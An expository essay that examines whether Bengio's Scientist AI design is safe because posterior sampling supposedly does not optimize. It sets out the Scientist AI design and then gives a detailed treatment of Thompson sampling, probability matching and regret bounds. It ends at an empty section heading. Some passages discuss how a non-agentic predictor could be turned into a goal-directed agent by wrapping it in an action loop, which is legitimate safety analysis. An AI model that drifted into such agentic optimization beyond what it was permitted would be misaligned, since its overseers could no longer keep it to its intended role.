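# Thompson sampling and the claim that Bayesian posterior sampling does not optimize

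## The claim about Scientist AI, and the terms needed to test it

Thompson sampling is a method for making the same kind of decision repeatedly when the best option is unknown at the start. The decision-maker assigns each hypothesis a probability, draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, takes the action that would be best if it were true, and updates the probabilities based on the result. William R. Thompson proposed this in 1933 for medical trials. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the aim was to get the best outcomes for patients while finding out which treatment works best. Few people noticed the method for the rest of the century. It is now common in online advertising and recommendation systems, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) also applies it to finding shortest paths, choosing product assortments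 and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.

Scientist AI is a design for advanced AI systems that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the programme. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit he founded in 2025, is building the system. A Scientist AI would consider many possible explanations of its data, give each a probability, and answer questions by averaging over the explanations.

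Bengio's argument treats a probability distribution over all plausible explanations as a safer basis for AI than training a system to maximize reward. Yet Thompson sampling comes close to maximizing reward by drawing from such a distribution. If drawing from the distribution were enough to limit optimization, Thompson sampling should be a poor optimizer, but it is a very good one. So the safety argument either makes a different claim or contains a mistake.

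### Hypotheses, probabilities and regret

Suppose a hospital has a familiar drug that cures half of all patients, and a new drug about which there are only two hypotheses. The "strong" hypothesis is that the new drug cures 80% of patients, and the "weak" hypothesis is that it cures 40%. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data come in. The hospital has no evidence favoring either one, so it sets both priors at 0.5. Two patients then take the new drug, and only one is cured.

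The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to what happened. This is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the strong hypothesis and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the weak one. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (cures 80%) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
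| Weak (cures 40%) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Posterior sampling means drawing a hypothesis at random with these probabilities, so "strong" is drawn 40% of the time. Drawing a hypothesis does not by itself assign a treatment to any patient. The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the next patient on the new drug, the chance of recovery is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56.

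The new drug has a 60% probability of being the worse of the two, but it gives the next patient a better chance of a cure (56% against 50%) because it is much better if the strong hypothesis is true. These probabilities don't determine which drug the hospital should give. A doctor who cares only about the next patient gives the new drug, while a doctor who follows Thompson gives it with probability 0.4. Someone who wanted to harm patients could use the same probabilities to choose the drug less likely to cure them.

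Over many patients, the hospital faces a bandit problem. It must choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know, and it learns about an option only by trying it. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with always taking the best option. With 100 patients, if the new drug is strong, giving everyone the familiar one results in a regret of 30 expected recoveries. If the new drug is weak, giving it to everyone results in a regret of 10.

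Bayesian regret averages these losses over the possible problems, weighting each by its prior probability. At the original 50–50 prior, "always familiar" has a Bayesian regret of 15 and "always new" has 5. The hospital can do better than both by learning from results. If it gives the new drug to the first 20 patients and continues only if at least 13 of them recover, its Bayesian regret is about 1.5. No rule can reach zero, because whichever drug the first patient gets is the wrong one under one of the two hypotheses.

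Thompson sampling gets close to the lowest achievable regret in a wide range of such problems. This is odd because it does not come from a calculation like dynamic programming, the standard exact method, which finds the best choice now by reasoning back from every later situation that choice could lead to. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, existing theory has not made clear what principle of optimization guides the method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as a common approximation to a fully Bayesian solution that would take too much computation to find. What Thompson sampling optimizes, and which part of it explains its performance, are open questions even among people who have no interest in AI safety.

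### The Scientist AI design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two components. A world model generates theories that explain the data, ideally with their posterior probabilities. Its prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. An inference machine then answers questions with the posterior predictive, the counterpart of the 0.56 above. Nobody can enumerate all the theories of the world, so neural networks have to approximate both the posterior and the average.

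*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer account. The component that answers, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language, together with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor evaluates them and averages over a small set of samples. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody acts on its answers. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses the words "estimator" and "generator" for much the same pair.

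Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis and acts on it, whereas the Predictor only averages over hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A Scientist AI would average across both, with no drive to run the experiment that could decide between them. Thompson sampling would pick one theory at random and act on it. If the theories predict different outcomes for that action, taking it also tests them.

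The argument that such a system is not an agent relies on three properties that Bengio and colleagues call pillars of agency. Each is a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that only fits its data is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one class double weight is.

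They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about, and that removing any one of these three pillars would therefore deal with most loss-of-control risks. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but limits the affordances to reporting the best estimate of a probability, and its design aims to eliminate goal-directedness.

The paper's discussion of language models exposes one weak point in this argument. A model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed by the paper's definition. But if its prompt contains a goal and other software carries out what it writes, the combined system can behave as if it were goal-directed. A pillar missing from a component may therefore be present in the larger system. Similarly, the hospital's table of posteriors does not rank outcomes, but adding a rule for giving out drugs so that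 patients recover introduces a preference for recovery.

### Three versions of the claim

The statement that Scientist AI is safe because it is Bayesian, and not a reward maximizer, could mean at least three things, none of which entails another. The no-goals claim is only that the Predictor has no goals of its own. The coverage claim is that sampling covers all the plausible hypotheses, while reward maximization settles on one solution. The weak-optimizer claim is that no system built on posterior sampling can optimize strongly.

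In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that their Scientist AI proposal "eliminates goal-directedness", and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the target as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". Bengio and colleagues made a more guarded claim in 2026, proving that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The main assumptions are that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training error and that training does not happen to concentrate on them. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The argument depends heavily on training the system without any reward for consequences. A Bayesian target helps because data and prior fix it completely, but the randomness of sampling plays little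 part.

The coverage claim goes back at least to an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, in which Bengio argued that reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood (fitting a model to make the observed data as probable as possible) are likely to pick one explanation and ignore others that fit just as well, because their training objectives don't require them to consider the others. More data may not fix this, since several causal models can remain consistent with even unlimited observations. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues drew a parallel with the difference between reward maximization, which can converge on any one policy that does well, and reward matching, which samples solutions with probability proportional to their reward and looks for all the ways the reward can be high.

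This is a good argument for caution. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but one predicts that an action will certainly do harm and the other predicts that it is harmless. Averaging gives a 50% chance of harm, which any sensible safety threshold would reject. A system that had settled on the harmless explanation would report zero. However, a real system only approximates the posterior. Bengio singles out missing hypotheses as the really serious danger. A network that wrongly gives a good theory almost no probability will almost never sample it, so its samples will not reveal that the theory is missing.

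But coverage describes how varied the solutions are, which is separate from how good they are. A method that finds all the ways of getting a high reward still finds high-reward solutions.

Nobody in the Scientist AI programme appears to have asserted the weak-optimizer claim, that samplers are inherently weak optimizers, and much of the programme's work counts against it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the new observations back in. They conceded that sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization" even without a formal reward function. They also hope to build on generative flow networks, a kind of sampler, and mention as a useful feature that adjusting a "temperature" setting, among other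 methods, can turn these networks into approximate optimizers for combinatorial problems.

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees concern misalignment arising inside the Predictor and "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They leave the safety of such systems to future work.

Bengio was even blunter in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. He said that once you have an honest predictor, you can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled an earlier criticism that the oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that the plan is to do something like this conversion while preserving the safety properties, and said he could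 have communicated the non-agentic part better.

This is consistent with the earlier blog post, in which Bengio already intended the same posterior to be used both to obtain actions and to reject unsafe ones. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a "completely non-agentic" AI, then adds the further aim of using it as a foundation for designing safe agents. A talk from April 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, opens with the same hope.

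The closest statement to the weak-optimizer claim is in a popular account. According to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*, LawZero aims to build a system with "no ability to act as an agent for a human user". Even this describes the system's intended purpose, not how strongly it could pursue a goal if someone gave it one.

The claim is still worth testing because it is so easy to infer. If reward maximization is dangerous because of how hard it optimizes, and posterior sampling is the recommended alternative, it is natural to suppose that posterior sampling optimizes less. The question also matters in practice, since LawZero lists agentic extensions of the Predictor among its current research directions. In such an extension, the Predictor's probabilities would help choose actions, so a Predictor with no goals and excellent coverage could still be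 part of a very strong optimizer. The place to look for evidence is the work on Thompson sampling, where researchers have measured, and in many cases proved, how much reward a decision rule can get from a posterior.

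## How Thompson sampling turns a posterior sample into a choice

Most of Thompson's 1933 paper is about computing P, the posterior probability that the first of two treatments is better, after doctors have tried each on a few patients. Thompson proposed using P while the trial was still running, by giving the first treatment to a fraction P of the next patients and the second to the rest. Ortega and Braun (2013) explain in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* that giving everyone the treatment that currently looks better risks permanently rejecting a better one that has done badly so far by chance. Splitting the patients exposes some of them to the worse treatment, but only for a while.

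In a second paper, in 1935, Thompson explained why the share should be exactly P and not some other share that grows with P. Write Q for 1 − P, and suppose the first treatment goes to a fraction f(P) of the patients. Then a patient wrongly gets the first treatment with probability Q × f(P), and wrongly gets the second with probability P × f(Q). These two risks are equal only if f(P) = P, and they then add up to 2PQ.

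That argument rests on even-handedness and doesn't show that the rule keeps the total small. With the hospital's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Thompson's split gives the next patient the worse drug with probability 0.48. Using the drug that is more likely to be better cuts this to 0.4. So if only the next patient counted, Thompson's rule would be a poor way to avoid the worse drug. Any advantage it has must come from what doctors learn from the results about treating later patients.

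Thompson may not have meant to randomize. In *Celebrating 70*, an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), the statistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote of fixing the "fraction" of patients given each treatment, more than a decade before the randomized clinical trial. Thompson also conceded that the rule was not the best possible, and hoped only for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

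According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), Herbert Robbins restated the problem in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, and the name "two-armed bandit" dates from 1956. The mathematician Peter Whittle recounted that the problem had so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany.

Medical researchers returned to Thompson's rule before internet companies did. Berry adapted it for cancer trials after moving to the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in 1999, because exact solutions to bandit problems are hard to interpret and don't allow randomization. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, uses a generalization of the rule to assign drugs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reports that nine of the trial's 23 arms have gone on to phase III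 testing.

*TSEC* (2021), a paper on online experiments, credits the wider revival of Thompson sampling to two publications. Scott wrote the first, *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (2010), at Google. A year later, Chapelle and Li at Yahoo published *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, which called the method surprisingly unpopular and suggested that a lack of theory might be the reason. Proofs that the method's regret grows slowly followed almost immediately.

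### The algorithm for yes/no results

The hospital had only two hypotheses about its new drug. In a real trial, each treatment (or "arm", in bandit terminology) could have any cure rate between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis is now a pair of cure rates, one for each treatment. The posterior for each rate is usually a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over this continuous range. The height of the Beta(a, b) curve at cure rate x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so starting with it treats every rate as equally plausible.

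This family makes Bayes' rule easy to apply. If the cure rate is x, a patient recovers with probability x, so observing a recovery multiplies the curve by x, which raises a by one. A failure multiplies it by 1 − x and raises b by one. Starting from the flat prior, an arm with S successes and F failures has the posterior Beta(S + 1, F + 1), so storing the two counts is enough. The mean, a/(a + b), is also the posterior predictive probability that the next patient on that arm recovers. As the counts grow, the curve narrows around the mean.

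A flat prior is convenient but not very realistic. Sokolova and colleagues object that it makes a 95% response rate as likely as a 50% one, and that it implies typical differences of around 40 percentage points between two treatments, when most real differences are a few points. Doctors with earlier data can use the same algorithm but start from higher counts, as if they had already seen some imaginary patients.

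Suppose six of ten patients have recovered on arm A, and one of two on arm B. The posteriors are Beta(7, 5) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B. One round of Thompson sampling then runs as follows:

1. Sample. The counts go in, and one cure rate per arm comes out, drawn at random from that arm's Beta distribution. Say the draws are 0.55 for A and 0.62 for B. Together they make up one complete hypothesis.
2. Maximize. The two drawn rates go in, and the name of the arm with the higher one comes out. Here it is B.
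3. Act. The next patient gets treatment B.
4. Observe. The patient recovers (1) or does not (0).
5. Update. The result goes in, and a new posterior for B comes out: Beta(3, 2) after a recovery, Beta(2, 3) after a failure. Arm A's posterior stays as it was, because nobody has learned anything about A.

The draws from this round play no further part. In the next round the algorithm samples afresh from the updated posteriors.

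Russo and colleagues print this procedure beside a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the arm with the highest estimated success rate. The only line that differs is the one that sets each arm's rate, which Thompson sampling draws from the Beta distribution and the greedy algorithm sets to the mean, a/(a + b). Both then choose the arm with the highest rate. With the counts above, the greedy algorithm compares 7/12 for A with 1/2 for B and assigns the next patient to A. It keeps choosing A as long as A's estimate stays above 1/2, collecting no more data on B, which only two patients have tried.

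*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) extends the method from yes-or-no rewards to any reward between 0 and 1 by adding a biased coin toss. A reward of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise. This keeps the expected reward the same, and the algorithm counts successes and failures as before. A current textbook treatment, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), gives the algorithm in the same form, with the coin toss.

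### Why an action's chance equals its probability of being best

Thompson's original rule set the share of patients given a treatment equal to P. The algorithm above follows this rule exactly without computing P.

The reason takes only a few lines. Step 2 picks an arm if, and only if, that arm is best under the hypothesis drawn in step 1. So the chance of picking B is the chance of drawing a hypothesis under which B is best. Step 1 draws hypotheses with their posterior probabilities, so this is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses under which B is best. That total is, by definition, the posterior probability that B is the best arm. In symbols, with D for the data so far and θ for a hypothesis,

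P(choose B) = Σ P(θ | D) × [1 if B is best under θ, otherwise 0] = P(B is best | D).

For continuous cure rates, an integral replaces the sum. The argument works for any number of arms and any posterior, provided the draws come from that posterior and a fixed rule breaks ties.

Chapelle and Li stress that there is no need to evaluate the integral, which can be very hard to compute. One random draw followed by one maximization selects each action with exactly the probability the integral would give. Calculating P was the laborious part in 1933, but a modern program can skip it.

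The calculation for arms A and B is easy to do by hand. Under Beta(2, 2), the probability that B's cure rate exceeds some value x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³. Averaging this expression over A's distribution, Beta(7, 5), gives the probability that B's rate exceeds A's. The average of x² is (7 × 8)/(12 × 13) = 14/39, and the average of x³ is (7 × 8 × 9)/(12 × 13 × 14) = 3/13. The result is 1 − 14/13 + 6/13 = 5/13, or about 0.38. Thompson sampling gives the next patient B with that probability.

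Suppose the next patient gets arm B and recovers. B's posterior becomes Beta(3, 2), and the probability that B is the better arm rises to 7/13, or about 0.54. If the patient doesn't recover, it falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. One more patient on arm A would change this probability much less, to about 0.34 after a recovery or 0.45 after a failure, because A already has ten results. B is therefore the more informative arm to try. Thompson sampling tries B fairly often because B's wide posterior produces some high draws, without calculating how informative either arm is.

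A three-arm example from Russo and colleagues shows how Thompson sampling divides experiments among the arms. The first two arms have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 successes on the first and 400 on the second, and the third has had two successes in five tries. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have about the same average, but only the third has a real chance of being the best. A cruder method, which usually picks the leading arm and occasionally picks one at random, would try both equally often.

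### Four things that go by the name of sampling

Some of the confusion about posterior sampling arises because people use the word "sampling" for at least four operations, which behave very differently as data accumulate. If 60 of 100 patients recover on arm A and 50 of 100 recover on arm B, the posteriors are Beta(61, 41) and Beta(51, 51). The success rates are 60% and 50%, as before, but they are now based on far more data.

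| What the procedure draws | Chance of B after 12 patients | Chance of B after 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis from the posterior | No action follows | No action follows |
| An outcome for each arm from the posterior predictive, then the arm with the better outcome | 11/24 (0.46) | 0.45 |
| An action with its probability of being best | 5/13 (0.38) | 0.08 |
| An action in proportion to its mean reward | 6/13 (0.46) | 0.46 |

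Drawing a hypothesis is only the first step of Thompson sampling, and yields a pair of cure rates such as 0.55 and 0.62.

Drawing outcomes means simulating one patient on each arm and choosing the arm whose patient recovers, with a coin toss if both recover or both fail. Russo and colleagues warn that readers commonly mistake this for Thompson sampling. The two look alike because both start from the posterior and choose the better of two random results. But whether a simulated patient recovers is random even when the doctors know the cure rates perfectly. More data removes uncertainty about the rates but not this randomness, so the chance of choosing B hardly changes.

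Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, so the extra evidence matters a great deal here. After 200 patients, the probability that B is the better arm has fallen to about 0.08. After 1,000 patients on each arm with the same success rates, it would be a few in a million, and the method would almost always choose A.

The last row uses only the means. At first they are 7/12 and 1/2, so B's share is 1/2 divided by 13/12, which is 6/13. After 200 patients B's share is 51/112. If the true cure rates are 60% and 50%, it would settle at 5/11 with unlimited data, and the rule would keep losing about 45 recoveries per thousand patients however long the trial lasts. The reward matching that Bengio and colleagues describe belongs in this row, so bounds proved for Thompson sampling do not automatically apply to it.

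After 12 patients, 5/13 and 6/13 are too close to tell the two rules apart in a short trial. Scott gives an even cleaner comparison, in which the means stay fixed. An arm with posterior Beta(20, 30) competes first with Beta(2, 1) and then with Beta(20, 10), which has the same mean as Beta(2, 1) but ten times the evidence. Using simulated draws, Scott estimates the first arm's probability of being best at about 18% against Beta(2, 1) and 0.8% against Beta(20, 10). Choosing in proportion to the means would give that arm a 37.5% chance of selection in both cases.

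"Probability matching" also has two meanings. Psychologists use it for a habit that Ortega and Braun describe in humans and animals, which is to predict random events by guessing each one in proportion to how often it occurs. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while matching is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so matching is a mistake when the guesser knows the probabilities. Thompson sampling instead matches the probability that an action is best, which moves towards 0 or 1 as the algorithm learns from the actions it tries.

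### Garrabrant's restatement

Matching can still look like an odd goal. Scott wrote in 2010 that the rule is not known to optimize any specific utility function. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposes an objective for it in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an online essay that openly favours the method. He considers a simple setting in which an agent knows which reward it is after, gets good feedback on it, and tries to do well only in the current round.

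Garrabrant compares Thompson sampling with two other ways of getting from a posterior to an action. Averaging takes the action with the highest expected reward across all hypotheses. The essay calls this "AIXI", after a theoretical model of an ideal agent, but notes that the real AIXI involves more. Plurality gives each hypothesis a vote for its own best action, weighted by its posterior probability, and takes the action with the most votes.

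The three rules give different results when the hospital chooses between its new drug and the familiar one. Averaging picks the new drug, because its average chance of a cure is 56%, compared with 50% for the familiar one. Plurality picks the familiar drug, because it has a 0.6 probability of being the better of the two. Thompson sampling picks the new drug with probability 0.4.

The restatement concerns the chance of picking the best action. Let p be the posterior probability that B is the best arm, and q the probability that the agent chooses B. The agent picks the best arm with probability q if B is best and 1 − q if A is best. The arithmetic average of these two probabilities, weighted by the posterior, is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Plurality, which always chooses the arm more likely to be best, maximizes this average.

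A geometric average multiplies values instead of adding them. The geometric average of the chance of picking the best action is q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), and its logarithm is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p. Thompson sampling sets q = p, so it is the rule that maximizes this average.

Suppose arm B has a 5/13 probability of being best and arm A has an 8/13 probability. Always choosing A has an arithmetic average chance of 0.62 of being right, compared with 0.53 for matching. On the geometric average, always choosing A scores zero, because it has no chance of being right if B is best and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Matching scores 0.51. The exploration comes from the geometric average's heavy penalty for ruling out any action that might be best. Scott's paper describes a range of rules between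 these two, which choose each action in proportion to its probability of being best, raised to some power. A power of one gives Thompson sampling. Squaring cuts B's chance of being chosen from 0.38 to 0.28, and higher powers approach plurality, which always chooses A.

A derivation that ends in q = p shows only which objective the rule fits, and someone who cares about recoveries needs a separate reason to care about a geometric average. Garrabrant's reason has to do with learning. Suppose a hypothesis is nearly true but wrongly predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. If it starts with enough probability, both averaging and plurality avoid the action, so the prediction is never tested and the hypothesis never loses weight. Taking random actions at a fixed rate would expose the error but waste that share of rounds forever. Letting the rate fade to zero isn't safe either,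 because the hypothesis might predict wolves only on days numbered with powers of two, and fading exploration can miss all of those days.

Thompson sampling takes the avoided action whenever the hypothesis it draws recommends that action. Each time no wolves appear, the wolf hypothesis becomes less probable. Garrabrant argues that as long as the true hypothesis starts with some probability, the chance of taking the right action tends to 1 and the share of rounds spent exploring tends to 0. He only sketches the proof. The agent also has to survive its experiments, because the same procedure will eventually test a correct prediction of wolves.

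Like plurality, Thompson sampling has one advantage over averaging, which is that it limits the influence of far-fetched hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicts an enormous reward for some action can dominate an average even if it is very improbable. Under plurality, its share of the votes is no larger than its probability, and under Thompson sampling, it determines the action no more often than that.

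How Thompson sampling behaves depends on what counts as one hypothesis. A hypothesis that sets the cure rate at 60% still leaves each patient's result uncertain, and Thompson sampling takes an ordinary average over that uncertainty when it looks for the best action under the drawn hypothesis. It treats only the uncertainty between hypotheses geometrically. If all the hypotheses are merged into one, Thompson sampling becomes plain averaging and stops exploring. If they are divided so finely that each one fixes the next patient's result on both arms, it becomes the drawing of imaginary outcomes, which still chose B 45% of the time after 200 patients. Garrabrant warns that too fine a division can lead to choosing actions in proportion to their utilities and "effectively never maximizing at all". A commenter on the essay used this dependence to argue against the method, giving the example of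 a suitcase lock where Thompson sampling keeps guessing combinations even though passing would yield more.

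## Why its losses stay close to the minimum

No method can avoid regret altogether, so calling Thompson sampling near-optimal means that its regret is little more than the minimum possible. That claim depends on whether the arms stay fixed as the run gets longer or are chosen to be the hardest possible for a run of a given length.

### What any method has to lose

Suppose arm A cures 60% of patients and arm B cures 50%. Only patients on B provide evidence about B, and each of them costs 0.1 expected recoveries. How many patients a good method has to spend on B depends on how hard it is to tell a 50% arm from one that would match or beat A. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

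KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the average amount by which one result shifts the log-odds towards the true rate p and away from a false rate q. KL(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, so a typical patient on B raises the odds against "B cures 60%" by only 2%.

If a method wrongly stops assigning B early in a run of T patients, its loss is proportional to T. It therefore needs odds of roughly T to 1 against B before stopping, and collecting that much evidence takes ln T / 0.0204 patients. For T = 10,000, this is about 451 patients and 45 lost recoveries, compared with 500 lost recoveries if every patient were assigned by coin toss. For a million patients, the loss is 68 recoveries, compared with 50,000 by coin toss.

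Lai and Robbins turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1985. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) uses a version that covers every method whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem. This condition excludes rules like "always choose A", which have no regret when A is best but high regret otherwise. In the long run, a method that meets the condition must pull each inferior arm at least ln T / KL(μ, μ*) times, where μ is that arm's average reward and μ* is the best arm's. Because the theorem describes a limit, the figure of 45 is a benchmark for T = 10,000, not a strict minimum.

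The logarithmic formula becomes useless when the arms are nearly equal. With a gap of 0.001 between two arms near 50%, it gives a loss of about 4,600 over 10,000 rounds, although pulling the wrong arm every time would lose only 10. For a given number of rounds T, the hardest problems have a gap that is difficult to detect but still large enough to cause a substantial loss. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, a method can pull each arm 1,000 times, which gives each estimated success rate a standard error of about 0.016. It could easily overlook a best arm that is 0.03 ahead, and would lose about 300 if it did so throughout. In general, the hardest gap for K arms is about √(K/T), and the resulting loss is about √(KT).

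The formal lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) states that under some priors, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is about 16 for K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds.

### Guarantees that match

Whether Thompson sampling is optimal had been an open question since 1933. Kaufmann and colleagues settled it for yes-or-no rewards and a flat prior on each arm by proving that the method reaches the Lai–Robbins limit. For any ε > 0, it pulls an inferior arm at most (1 + ε)(ln T + ln ln T)/KL(μ, μ*) times, plus a constant that doesn't depend on T. The ln ln T term becomes negligible beside ln T as T grows, so the leading term is the smallest possible.

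The difficult part of the proof deals with early bad luck on the best arm. If the first few patients assigned to that arm happen to do badly, the algorithm might rarely choose it for a long time, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that such long gaps are so improbable that they add only a constant to the total loss.

Later in 2012, Agrawal and Goyal gave a simpler proof of the logarithmic result in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*. They set a threshold between the success rates of an inferior arm and the best one. Let p be the probability that the best arm's random draw lands above the threshold. When the inferior arm's draw is below the threshold, the algorithm picks that arm at most (1 − p)/p times as often as the best arm. If p is 0.9, that is at most one ninth as often. Each pull of the best arm adds data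 that pushes p towards 1, so these mistakes soon become rare. The other mistakes, about ln T / KL(μ, μ*) of them, occur when the inferior arm's draw is above the threshold.

Agrawal and Goyal used the same argument to prove a worst-case bound proportional to √(KT ln T), answering an open problem posed by Chapelle and Li. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(ln T), up to a constant. Like the logarithmic results, the bound holds for every fixed set of success rates, so the flat prior is part of the algorithm and doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs.

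Bubeck and Liu proved that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over T rounds with K arms is at most 14√(KT) for any prior over reward distributions between 0 and 1, including priors under which a result on one arm is informative about others. For some priors, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least (1/20)√(KT). These bounds differ by a factor of 280, so they show that the rate of growth is optimal but not that the constant is.

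Later papers have mostly worked on the remaining gaps. With Gaussian priors, Thompson sampling's worst-case regret exceeds √(KT) by a factor of √(ln K), which is only about 1.5 for ten arms. The factor arises because each of the K − 1 inferior arms has its own chance of drawing too high a value. *MOTS* (2020) reports a proof that no better analysis can remove the factor, and instead removes it by clipping the posterior. *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) removes it by adding a greedy step, while keeping the Lai–Robbins constant.

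*MINTS* (Wang, June 2026) shows that these guarantees do not require a full posterior. Wang's algorithm puts a prior only on which arm is best. It scores the hypothesis "arm 3 is best" by finding the success rates that fit the data most closely among those that make arm 3 best. It then draws an arm according to these scores. The algorithm still attains the Lai–Robbins constant exactly, and its worst-case bound is proportional to √(KT ln K). It also benefits from known structure. For example, if a drug's benefit is known to rise with the dose and then fall, the leading term of the regret includes only the two doses next to the best one, however many others there are.

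### Two arms with the same distribution

Probability matching means that, given the data so far, the arm Thompson sampling chooses has the same distribution as the best arm. Russo and Van Roy (2013) used this fact in a short proof in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*.

One analysis of Thompson sampling's losses starts from a rival family of methods, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. A UCB algorithm calculates an upper bound for each arm, the highest average reward still plausible given the data, and pulls the arm with the highest bound. Arms with few results have high bounds, so they get tried.

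Write f for an arm's true average reward and U for any upper bound calculated from the data. The regret in one round is

f(best) − f(chosen) = [f(best) − U(best)] + [U(best) − U(chosen)] + [U(chosen) − f(chosen)].

Under Thompson sampling, the middle bracket averages zero. Suppose U is 0.8 for arm A and 0.9 for arm B, and the best arm is A with probability 8/13 and B with probability 5/13. Then U(best) averages about 0.84. The chosen arm has the same probabilities, so U(chosen) also averages about 0.84.

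The bracket f(best) − U(best) is positive only when the upper bound is too low for the best arm, which is rare if U is set high enough. The remaining term, U(chosen) − f(chosen), is the amount by which U overstates the chosen arm. After n pulls of an arm, this is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so over N pulls the total is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is less than 2√N. Across K arms and T rounds, the sum of these totals is largest when each arm gets T/K pulls, and it comes to 2√(KT), which is where the square root in the bound comes from.

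Thompson sampling never calculates U. The equation holds for every possible U, so a mathematician can choose the most convenient one after the fact, while a UCB algorithm's performance depends on the bound it uses. Russo and Van Roy's choice gave a limit of 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)) when there are more rounds than arms. Bubeck and Liu used the same equation with a tighter U, in which the allowance for uncertainty falls to zero once an arm has been pulled T/K times. This removed the logarithm and gave a limit of 14√(KT).

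Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026) recently used the same step in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* to study how a vague prior affects regret. In their problem, d numbers describe each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Earlier bounds multiplied the long-run regret by the spread of the prior over the weights. Zhu and colleagues proved that the spread only adds a one-off amount to the regret. With ten weights, 10,000 rounds, a noise variance of 1, actions of length at most 1 and a total prior variance of 10,000, the older formula gives about 100,000 and the new one gives 2,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also proved a lower bound indicating that no algorithm can avoid the one-off addition.

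### The price of information

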